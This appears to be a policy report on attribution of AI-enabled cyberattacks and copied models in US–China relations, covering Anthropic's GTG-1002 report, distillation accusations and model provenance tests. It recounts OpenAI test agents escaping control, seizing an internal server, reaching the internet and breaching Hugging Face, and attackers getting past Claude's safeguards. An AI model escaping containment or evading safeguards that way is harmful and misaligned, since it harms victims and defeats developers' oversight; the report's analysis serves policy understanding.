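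Sukin and Hedgecock cite a game at the US Naval War College in which officers were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation. In an Israeli game about a regional crisis, by contrast, the American and Russian sides nearly started fighting, and one participant was struck by how fast a local cyber incident could turn into armed conflict.

Neither game shows how often such a crisis would escalate. Players in one room influence one another, so a game with 20 people may amount to a single observation. The organisers also decide what the players know and which options they have, and players face no real consequences for a wrong decision. To learn how players react to uncertain blame, organisers would have to run the same AI incident many times and change only the evidence against the suspect.

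A single game can still expose a practical gap in how the two sides share evidence. If an American team and a Chinese team each received half of the logs from the port attack, the organisers could see whether anyone asked for the other half, who had authority to release it, and how long the reply took.

### From support for retaliation to support for talks

The experiments agree with the historical record in one respect, which is that the United States kept talking to China after large, secret thefts of data that Beijing denied. *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021) links American tolerance of cyberattacks to uncertainty. Yet in 2015 American intelligence leaders were fairly confident about who had taken the personnel files, so doubt can't be the whole explanation. Abramson and Baram, whose work Sukin and Hedgecock summarise, found that states often look for a face-saving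 way to avoid escalation after a cyberattack even when they are confident who did it.

The Belgrade bombing, after which China suspended talks despite an American apology, fits these findings less well. Bloch and McManus would expect a hostile act to provoke more anger when the attacker admits to it than when the attacker denies it. But the attackers in their experiments admitted to a deliberate attack, whereas the United States said the bombing was a mistake, and China did not believe that explanation. A developer whose AI agent escaped and damaged foreign systems would be in a similar position to the United States, and these experiments did not test how people respond to that kind of admission.

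Respondents in these experiments are also almost always citizens of the country under attack or outside observers, but the accused government may be the one that leaves the talks, as in 2014. Public opinion may matter less in that decision than an official's wish to protect colleagues from prosecution. Governments also influence what the public knows, as Beijing did when it held back news of the American apologies in May 1999.

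In a more direct experiment, researchers could describe the port attack to matched samples in both countries, vary how certain the attribution is and who announces it, and ask whether the next round of AI talks should go ahead, wait for an inquiry or be cancelled. They could also ask the same people about sanctions and cyber retaliation, to see whether those who want to punish the other side also want to stop talking to it.

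## Accusations over AI-enabled cyberattacks

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its AI model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. Eight months later, AI agents that OpenAI had lost control of during a test broke into Hugging Face, and for a week nobody knew whose they were. These two cases come closest to the imagined port attack, although neither shut down anything like a port. China makes its own accusations, mostly against the US National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying. China denies American claims about Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says is preparing to sabotage American infrastructure.

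### How investigators name an attacker

Investigators usually start with the servers, internet addresses and accounts used in an attack. These rarely lead straight to the attacker, who can rent or hijack machines in a third country, but a server used in two attacks can link them. Malicious software can also link attacks, because groups that write their own tend to reuse parts of it. Investigators also study the attackers' habits, such as their working hours, language settings, repeated mistakes and choice of victims. A careful attacker can fake any of this evidence, as Russian military intelligence did when it used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

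Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as an intercepted message, an informant's report or data from the attackers' own computers. Such evidence can show whether a government ordered the attack, which the other clues rarely do. But publishing it would reveal to the other side how the agency got it. Accusers therefore tend to publish only their weaker evidence, and the accused can reply, often correctly, that it proves little.

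AI makes some of these clues less useful. An agent may leave no distinctive tools, because it can write new code for each victim or run widely used security-testing programs. It can also operate at any hour and through holidays, so only the activity of the people supervising it follows office hours, and they leave fewer traces the less they supervise.

AI developers can be a new source of evidence about cyberattacks. When attackers use a model over the internet, the model runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can record the accounts, times and instructions. A victim sees only what happened on its own network, while the developer may see the attackers planning against many victims at once. If the attackers download a model and run it themselves, the developer sees nothing. Even when there are logs, outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account of what they contain.

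### The case against GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and breached a handful. Over ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November.

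Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the model, then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. Claude's output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's online summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

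The full report is 13 pages long and mostly covers the stages of the attack and how the work was divided between people and the model. It names no victims and gives no reasons for blaming China. It also leaves out technical indicators, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that would let others search for the same intruder. The online summary describes the company's confidence in the attribution as "high", also without giving reasons. Intelligence agencies have rules for using such terms, but a private company can decide for itself what they mean.

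Anthropic staff later gave some reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups and that the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. In December Logan Graham, who leads the team that studies dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's models, gave a similar list to two U.S. House subcommittees, adding the operators' lunch breaks and the network they used to hide their access to Claude.

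The working hours suggest people in China's time zone, which Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines share. Time off on Chinese holidays would narrow that down, but neither Klein nor Graham said which holiday they meant. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, but China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. The operators may have kept some accounts into October, or Anthropic may have looked at their earlier use of Claude; publishing the dates would settle the question.

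Even proof that the attackers kept Chinese office hours would not show whether they worked for a ministry, a contractor or a well-organised gang. The link to the Chinese state therefore rests mainly on the overlaps with earlier groups, the choice of victims, and evidence that Klein said he could not share.

### What the critics doubted

Most of the criticism was about how much the AI had done. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks the AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the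 results were. Klein himself said that building the system around Claude had taken the most human work. Even if all these doubts were justified, the group could still be Chinese.

Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, raised a point that matters more for attribution, which was that outsiders had little way to check the report without technical indicators. With them, another security company could have searched its own records for the same servers and judged independently whether they matched earlier Chinese operations. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately let defenders use the indicators without showing the attackers which traces had given them away, but it left Chinese specialists with nothing to examine.

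Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the group's choice of model odd. Chinese state hackers have private models, and a big American developer is more likely than most to notice misuse. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. An outsider who wanted Washington to blame China would also have had reason to use an American model and work Chinese hours, as the formal models of impersonation would predict. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the overlaps with earlier groups make it less likely. But Anthropic has not published those overlaps, so others can't rule out impersonation.

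Anthropic also had its own interests. It admitted in its report that attackers had got past its safeguards, which a company has little reason to invent. But the report also drew attention to the power of its product, and in the same testimony Graham urged Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Beijing could cite that as a reason to distrust the attribution, whether or not it influenced Anthropic's analysts.

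### Beijing's reply and its effect on talks

China answered within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and repeated that China opposes hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Lin announced no countermeasures.

The accusation became blunter as American politicians repeated it. On 2 December two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director about the attack and attributed the claims to Anthropic. Two weeks later, at the House hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Anthropic had made the slightly weaker claim that a state-sponsored group was responsible, and Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign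 governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well be American, but the statement doesn't describe an attack on the United States in particular.

Magaziner wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Trump had just agreed to allow. While Congress debated the attack, the administration was loosening a restriction on China. The trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in South Korea two weeks before Anthropic's report held. The following May, Trump visited Beijing and the AI talks restarted.

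This response looks like the one to Mandiant's 2013 report, when a company accused Chinese hackers of espionage and the two governments kept talking. But it is a weak test of whether AI talks can survive such accusations, because there were no AI talks to suspend in November 2025. Beijing could also treat the accusation as one company's opinion. La Nación (2026) reported that in September 2026 American agencies themselves accused Chinese developers of distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that China again called the charge unfounded while asking for more cooperation.

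### The break-in at Hugging Face

No hostile government was behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company could not have known that for the first week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a model hosted by its developer or run a downloadable model without restrictions. It informed law enforcement and named no suspect.

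Hugging Face privately suspected a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced models. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said this was because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The guess was right, but a well-funded intelligence service might also have built a sophisticated agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human attacker could sell. That made ordinary criminals less likely suspects, though spies might have wanted the same datasets.

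The answer came from comparing records that the two companies held separately. The dates below follow the technical report that OpenAI published later.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise part of the company's systems | Nobody notices the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 | Discloses the attack, with the culprit unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
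| 19 | | Receives an alert about odd activity inside its own systems |
| 20 | Confirms that the two sets of records match | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and makes contact |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's investigators had found the credentials in files from an outside account where the agents stored material. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Any one of these matches might have been a coincidence, but together they left little doubt. The identification came a week after the attack ended and required evidence from both companies.

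Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that its agent was the source. According to Fox Business, two people told Reuters that the company realised this on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI said it first found evidence of a link on 20 July and that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies. If the two people were right, OpenAI knew for about four days before it told the victim.

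The two companies' first descriptions of the attack also differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both, because the agents used the credentials to upload the dataset. Each company had first described the part it could see. If the accounts had come from rival governments, the difference could easily have looked like a lie.

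The companies also differed at first in how much they disclosed. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the detailed account from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI published its full technical report only later.

### An accident that needed explaining

OpenAI's claim that the incident was an accident depends on its staff having missed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's tests had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test responsible, but the team on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw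 they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

Delangue wrote that Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. China rejected a similar explanation for the 1999 Belgrade bombing, partly because it did not believe that so many reviewers could all have missed the mistake. If the agents had broken into a company in Hangzhou instead, Chinese officials could have made the same argument against OpenAI. OpenAI brought in outsiders to review the incident, including the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. But all three are American, and a suspicious Chinese government would probably want reviewers that OpenAI had not chosen.

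Nobody ordered the attack in this incident, so the question of which government ordered it has no answer. A government could still bear some responsibility for failing to supervise a company on its territory, but that complaint is much easier to discuss without breaking off talks than an accusation of sabotage.

Hugging Face helped by publishing the facts before it had identified the culprit and by not guessing in public. OpenAI could then come forward without contradicting anyone. In the port case, Washington might accuse Beijing on the third day. If an American developer found its own agent in the logs on the seventh day, it would have to tell its government that the accusation was wrong, and its lawyers might advise it to say nothing. A Chinese developer that found its own agent would have to admit to Beijing that the Americans had been at least partly right.

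Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Specialists in both countries could use a downloadable model in the same way in a joint inquiry.

The incident seems to have strengthened the case for US–China talks, judging by how the Tsinghua centre CISS used it. In an interview published soon afterwards in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), the Stanford scholar Graham Webster argued that both governments had reason to fear criminals and terrorists with such tools. Vinh Nguyen, who worked on US–China cyber discussions for more than a decade, was gloomier and thought trust was so low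 that only a serious incident would force the two sides to agree on anything. He also expected that if criminals attacked Americans with downloadable Chinese models, some Americans would blame China, which would confuse the models' developers with their users.

### Chinese accusations against the NSA

Chinese agencies have used similar evidence to accuse the NSA of hacking. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed the NSA for breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They counted 41 hacking tools and reported that most matched or closely resembled NSA tools leaked in 2016 and 2017 by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Nearly all the activity took place during US East Coast working hours, with none on weekends, Memorial Day or Independence Day.

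This evidence deserves some weight if Anthropic's evidence from office hours does. The match between tools is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone could download many of them after the leak. But the university is an obvious target for American intelligence, and spying on foreign networks is the NSA's job. The accusation is plausible, although the published evidence doesn't prove it.

In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they named and described as NSA employees, over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games there. This was the closest Chinese equivalent to the 2014 American charges against Chinese officers, which had ended the cyber working group. Washington didn't break off contact in response, and American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva less than four weeks later. With tariffs above 100% on both sides, the negotiators had strong reasons to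 meet despite the accusations.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time and supplies it to the country's power, finance, transport and defence networks. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry wrote on WeChat that the agency had used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" and had tried to get into a timing system in 2023 and 2024. The ministry mentioned evidence but did not include it in the post, though China's national computer emergency centre also published a technical analysis. If the ministry is right about the timing system, this was not an ordinary espionage target, because disrupting it could affect banks and power grids, but the post does not establish that the intruders meant to disrupt anything.

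Chinese officials often use these cases to answer American accusations. In March 2025, after the United States charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking, Lin Jian pointed to two cyberattacks on Chinese targets that a Chinese agency had exposed the previous December (Xinhua, *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack*, 2025). The post about the time centre similarly said that Washington accuses others of what it does itself. That may be true, since both countries spy on a large scale, but it does not answer the charges against the 12 people.

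At other times Beijing denies the charge. In August 2025 American and allied agencies, including Spain's, published an advisory on Salt Typhoon that named three Chinese entities. When a Spanish journalist asked about them, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that China opposes hacking and also opposes "spreading disinformation out of political agenda" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025).

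### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand described Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state group that had entered American infrastructure networks, including some on Guam, the site of major US bases. In February 2024 American agencies added that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The group mostly used programs already installed on its victims' computers, so it left few tools of its own for investigators to compare. It also disguised its traffic by sending it through hijacked home and office routers.

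China's virus response centre published three reports on Volt Typhoon in 2024. The first, in April, linked the activity to Dark Power, a ransomware gang, partly because of shared internet addresses. The centre accused American agencies of exaggerating the threat to win money and surveillance powers from Congress. The later reports described Volt Typhoon as an American disinformation campaign. In October the centre cited Marble, a CIA program published by WikiLeaks in 2017 and designed to disguise malicious code, as evidence that American agencies could plant foreign-language text and frame other countries.

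These claims are hard to reconcile. If a criminal gang was responsible, the intrusions were real and the two governments disagree about who carried them out, but if American agencies invented the group, there was no Chinese or criminal intruder to identify. Shared addresses are also weak evidence when attackers use hijacked routers, because several groups may control the same routers. Marble shows at most that the CIA could disguise its code, and the Volt Typhoon case hardly depends on planted text.

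The claim that the intrusions were invented fits the evidence worst. A small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, has publicly described finding the intruders in its network after a call from the FBI. Four allied governments joined the original accusation, although they rely partly on American intelligence. The intruders' link to the Chinese state remains uncertain in public, as does their purpose, since access to a power network can serve espionage as well as sabotage.

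Chinese officials may have taken a different position in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that American and Chinese officials had discussed the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning. The remarks were ambiguous, and the account came from people familiar with the American side. If the account is accurate, the two governments communicated seriously about a disputed attack while Beijing was still publicly denying any involvement.

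## Accusations over copied models and stolen weights

The American accusation closest to the new AI talks came on 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York session. Three US agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on answers collected from American ones. The companies had allegedly done this without a break-in, by opening accounts as any customer might and asking millions of questions. Stealing a model's weights is a different act that leaves different evidence.

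### Two ways to copy a model

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send prompts through an interface and get text back. A rival lab can use that text to train a model of its own, called the student:

1. The lab writes thousands or millions of prompts about a skill it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers.
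3. It throws out bad answers, for instance code that doesn't run.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the lab adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word or word fragment (a "token") of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigned to it. The loss shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's answer. The lab trains the student without access to the teacher's weights.

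A lab can also use the teacher model as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek could then use the grades to train its own model by trial and error. The paper also describes prompts that had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Developers often hide a model's real reasoning, partly to keep rivals from training on it, and prompts like these produce a substitute.

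Training one model on another's outputs can work without an enormous number of examples. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, and they became much better at mathematics and programming.

Still, a student model learns mainly the skills its makers asked the teacher about, and they need a capable model of their own to start from. Someone who copies the weights gets all of the teacher's abilities at once, including those the developer blocks or has not yet released. The thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that notices distillation can at least close the accounts involved, but it can't recall stolen weights or cut off access to them.

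Anthropic argues that distilled models are dangerous too, because they are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. That is plausible, since a model trained on another model's coding answers is unlikely to learn from them to refuse questions about biological weapons. But a Chinese lab can add its own safeguards, and Anthropic's post includes no tests of whether the accused labs did.

### The accusations of 2026

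OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new, disguised methods to get round its defences, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. The same month Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three labs. In written testimony for a committee hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation.

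The US government made the same accusation that month, when Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, but the visit went ahead three weeks later. A State Department cable then named three companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

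In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign, which it traced to operators linked to the technology company Alibaba. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) gives the letter's figures. Anthropic raised its count again two days after the agencies' statement, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the new total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

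| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| | | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| | | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million from 22 April to 5 June, about 25,000 accounts |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | "Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" |
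| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million from May to July, over 3,500 accounts |

DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February. The two Alibaba figures are hard to compare because their periods overlap, yet the first works out to roughly 1,200 exchanges per account and the second to about 43,000. The operators may have moved to fewer, busier accounts, or Anthropic may have counted accounts differently.

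### What the three agencies alleged

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the statement of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. It describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one. It also lists which American models each company used.

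Some entries on those lists are questionable. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the 12 came out later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and written the wrong dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research, including work on data.

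None of this clears the companies, because Anthropic's account records are separate evidence. But mistakes that an outsider can find in a few minutes make it easier for Beijing to dismiss the rest of the evidence.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and gave no reason there. US intelligence agencies usually use "likely" to mean a probability of about 55–80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summed up the American position as saying that political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without ordering it. Awareness is a weaker claim than encouragement, since a ministry can know about a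 practice without encouraging it. It is also hard to refute. American newspapers had been reporting on distillation by Chinese labs for over a year, so Chinese officials surely knew at least of the allegation.

### Is distillation theft?

Two Chinese ministries responded the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was milder, objecting to smears but saying that the two countries, as major AI powers, should cooperate more, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

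The Commerce Ministry both denied the accusation and defended the practice. Those positions are compatible if Chinese companies distil models without breaking the law, and the legal case against them is uncertain. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so a developer can't easily claim to own what its model writes. It has to rely mainly on its terms of service, which typically forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing model. Customers who used their own money and accounts also paid for the answers, and the developer still has its model.

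American developers are in an awkward position to complain about unlicensed training because, as CyberScoop noted, artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work. China's Commerce Ministry also said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese labs publish their weights under licences that allow distillation. DeepSeek expressly permits others to distil R1. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't sell Claude in China, and it describes false accounts, resellers and prompts designed to extract reasoning it had chosen not to show. The better American argument is therefore that the labs used deception to get access, which would apply even if they had never trained on the answers. China's reply, as Chen and Li report it, focuses on distillation and doesn't address the false accounts.

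So the two governments disagree more about whether the conduct was wrong than about who did what. More forensic work would not resolve that disagreement, though it might establish how much of a Chinese model's ability came from an American one.

### The dialogue opened anyway

On the day the agencies published their statement, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Twelve days later he met He Lifeng in New York and announced that the AI dialogue was under way. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thought the meeting had succeeded because both sides had agreed to keep talking. He told Lim and Kok that sensitive subjects such as distillation could come up at later meetings (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

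Three agencies formally accused named companies and hinted at the Chinese state's involvement, but this did not stop talks that both governments wanted. The episode is a better test of whether accusations can derail talks than Anthropic's hacking report of November 2025, because this time there was a meeting to cancel.

Still, this was an easy test for the talks. Nobody had died, no port had closed, and the agencies charged no Chinese official. China had made its countermeasures conditional on American action, so it could protest without leaving the talks. Xi's state visit was days away, and either side would have damaged it by cancelling them. The accusation also came before the dialogue opened, so the case can't show whether an accusation would break up talks that had already begun to deal with distillation. If Chen is right, the negotiators had only postponed that subject.

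Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the new arrangement gave no role to private companies. The companies hold nearly all the evidence in a distillation dispute.

### Account records

Anthropic attributed the three February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by comparing internet addresses, the data attached to each request, and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced the request data to particular researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and the lab moved nearly half of that traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

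If the data really led to named employees, it is strong evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of why. A developer's records stop when the answer leaves its servers, so they can't show whether the customer trained a model on it. The three agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude's coding tool for its own software work. Begeek mentions a campaign linked to Moonshot in which Claude analysed surveillance video. Some of the exchanges in Anthropic's totals may therefore come from customers who were using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it, rather than copying it.

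Resellers also make it harder to tell which lab is behind the copying. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A reseller could also keep the model's answers and sell them to several labs, none of which would appear in the developer's records.

Anthropic said it had passed its technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, but it did not include them in its public post, so Chinese specialists again had little to check. Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which gives Beijing the same reason for distrust as in the hacking case.

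### Traces of one model in another

Investigators have to examine a lab's model to find out whether the lab trained it on a rival model's answers. A chatbot sometimes identifies itself as another company's model, but this proves little, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts that any lab might have collected by accident.

Style is more informative. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. A model that writes like the one it is suspected of copying therefore deserves a closer look. But the program could also easily tell DeepSeek's writing from ChatGPT's and Claude's, so anything DeepSeek learned from them did not make it a stylistic copy. A lab could also try to disguise the source of the answers it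 collected by having a third model rewrite them before training.

A developer can improve its chances by watermarking its model's text in advance. A text watermark uses a secret key to bias the model's choice of words, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student model trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the pattern. They detected it with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. The test required access to the student's weights, and many Chinese labs publish the weights of their models.

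The three agencies recommend a related measure, in which developers secretly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. A watermark would do less harm to an innocent customer and would also produce evidence, although Beijing might suspect that an American company had searched for a key that happened to fit. The company could answer that objection by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key before the suspect model came out.

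### Do two models share weights?

If a lab trains copied weights further, statistical tests can detect that the new model and the original share an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, base their tests on the fact that developers start training from random numbers and that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections produces a model that behaves exactly as before.

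If two labs trained their models separately, then, the hundredth unit in one has no special resemblance to the hundredth unit in the other. The tester measures how similar the two models are unit by unit, then shuffles one of them *T* times and measures again. If *k* of the shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the original did, the test gives

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a better match, *p* is one in 1,000, meaning that two independently started models would produce a result that extreme at most once in 1,000 tests. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models and correctly identified every related pair.

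This guarantee holds whatever data the labs used. A student model trained only on another model's answers starts from its own random weights, so the test should find the two models unrelated. The test could therefore help distinguish stolen weights from distillation, which comparing the models' answers can't do reliably.

A thief who knows about the test can defeat the simple version by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first matches the two models' units by how they respond to the same inputs. It withstands shuffling and changes to the model's structure, and the researchers could use it to trace how Meta had cut down one of its Llama models to start a smaller one. Its false-alarm rate is no longer exact, although in experiments it behaved as if it were.

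Both versions of the test require the weights of both models. An American company that suspected theft would have to submit its own weights, which are its most valuable secret, and so would a Chinese company that sells its model only as a service.

Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another using only the models' answers. They send the same prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and a set of unrelated models, and check whether the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the others. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were parent and offspring, and it detected 80–90% of all such pairs.

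Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many true copies are in the pool. Suppose a test detects 85% of copies, wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and is run on 1,000 models, 20 of them copies. It will flag 17 copies and about ten unrelated models, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. A heavily distilled student might also agree with its teacher unusually often, so a positive result would not show which kind of copying had happened.

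### Pangu and Qwen

In 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama 3-V, a model that could read images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers then exposed the copying by showing that Llama 3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, which MiniCPM had learned to do from scans they had labelled but never published. Llama 3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The Stanford students apologised and withdrew the model.

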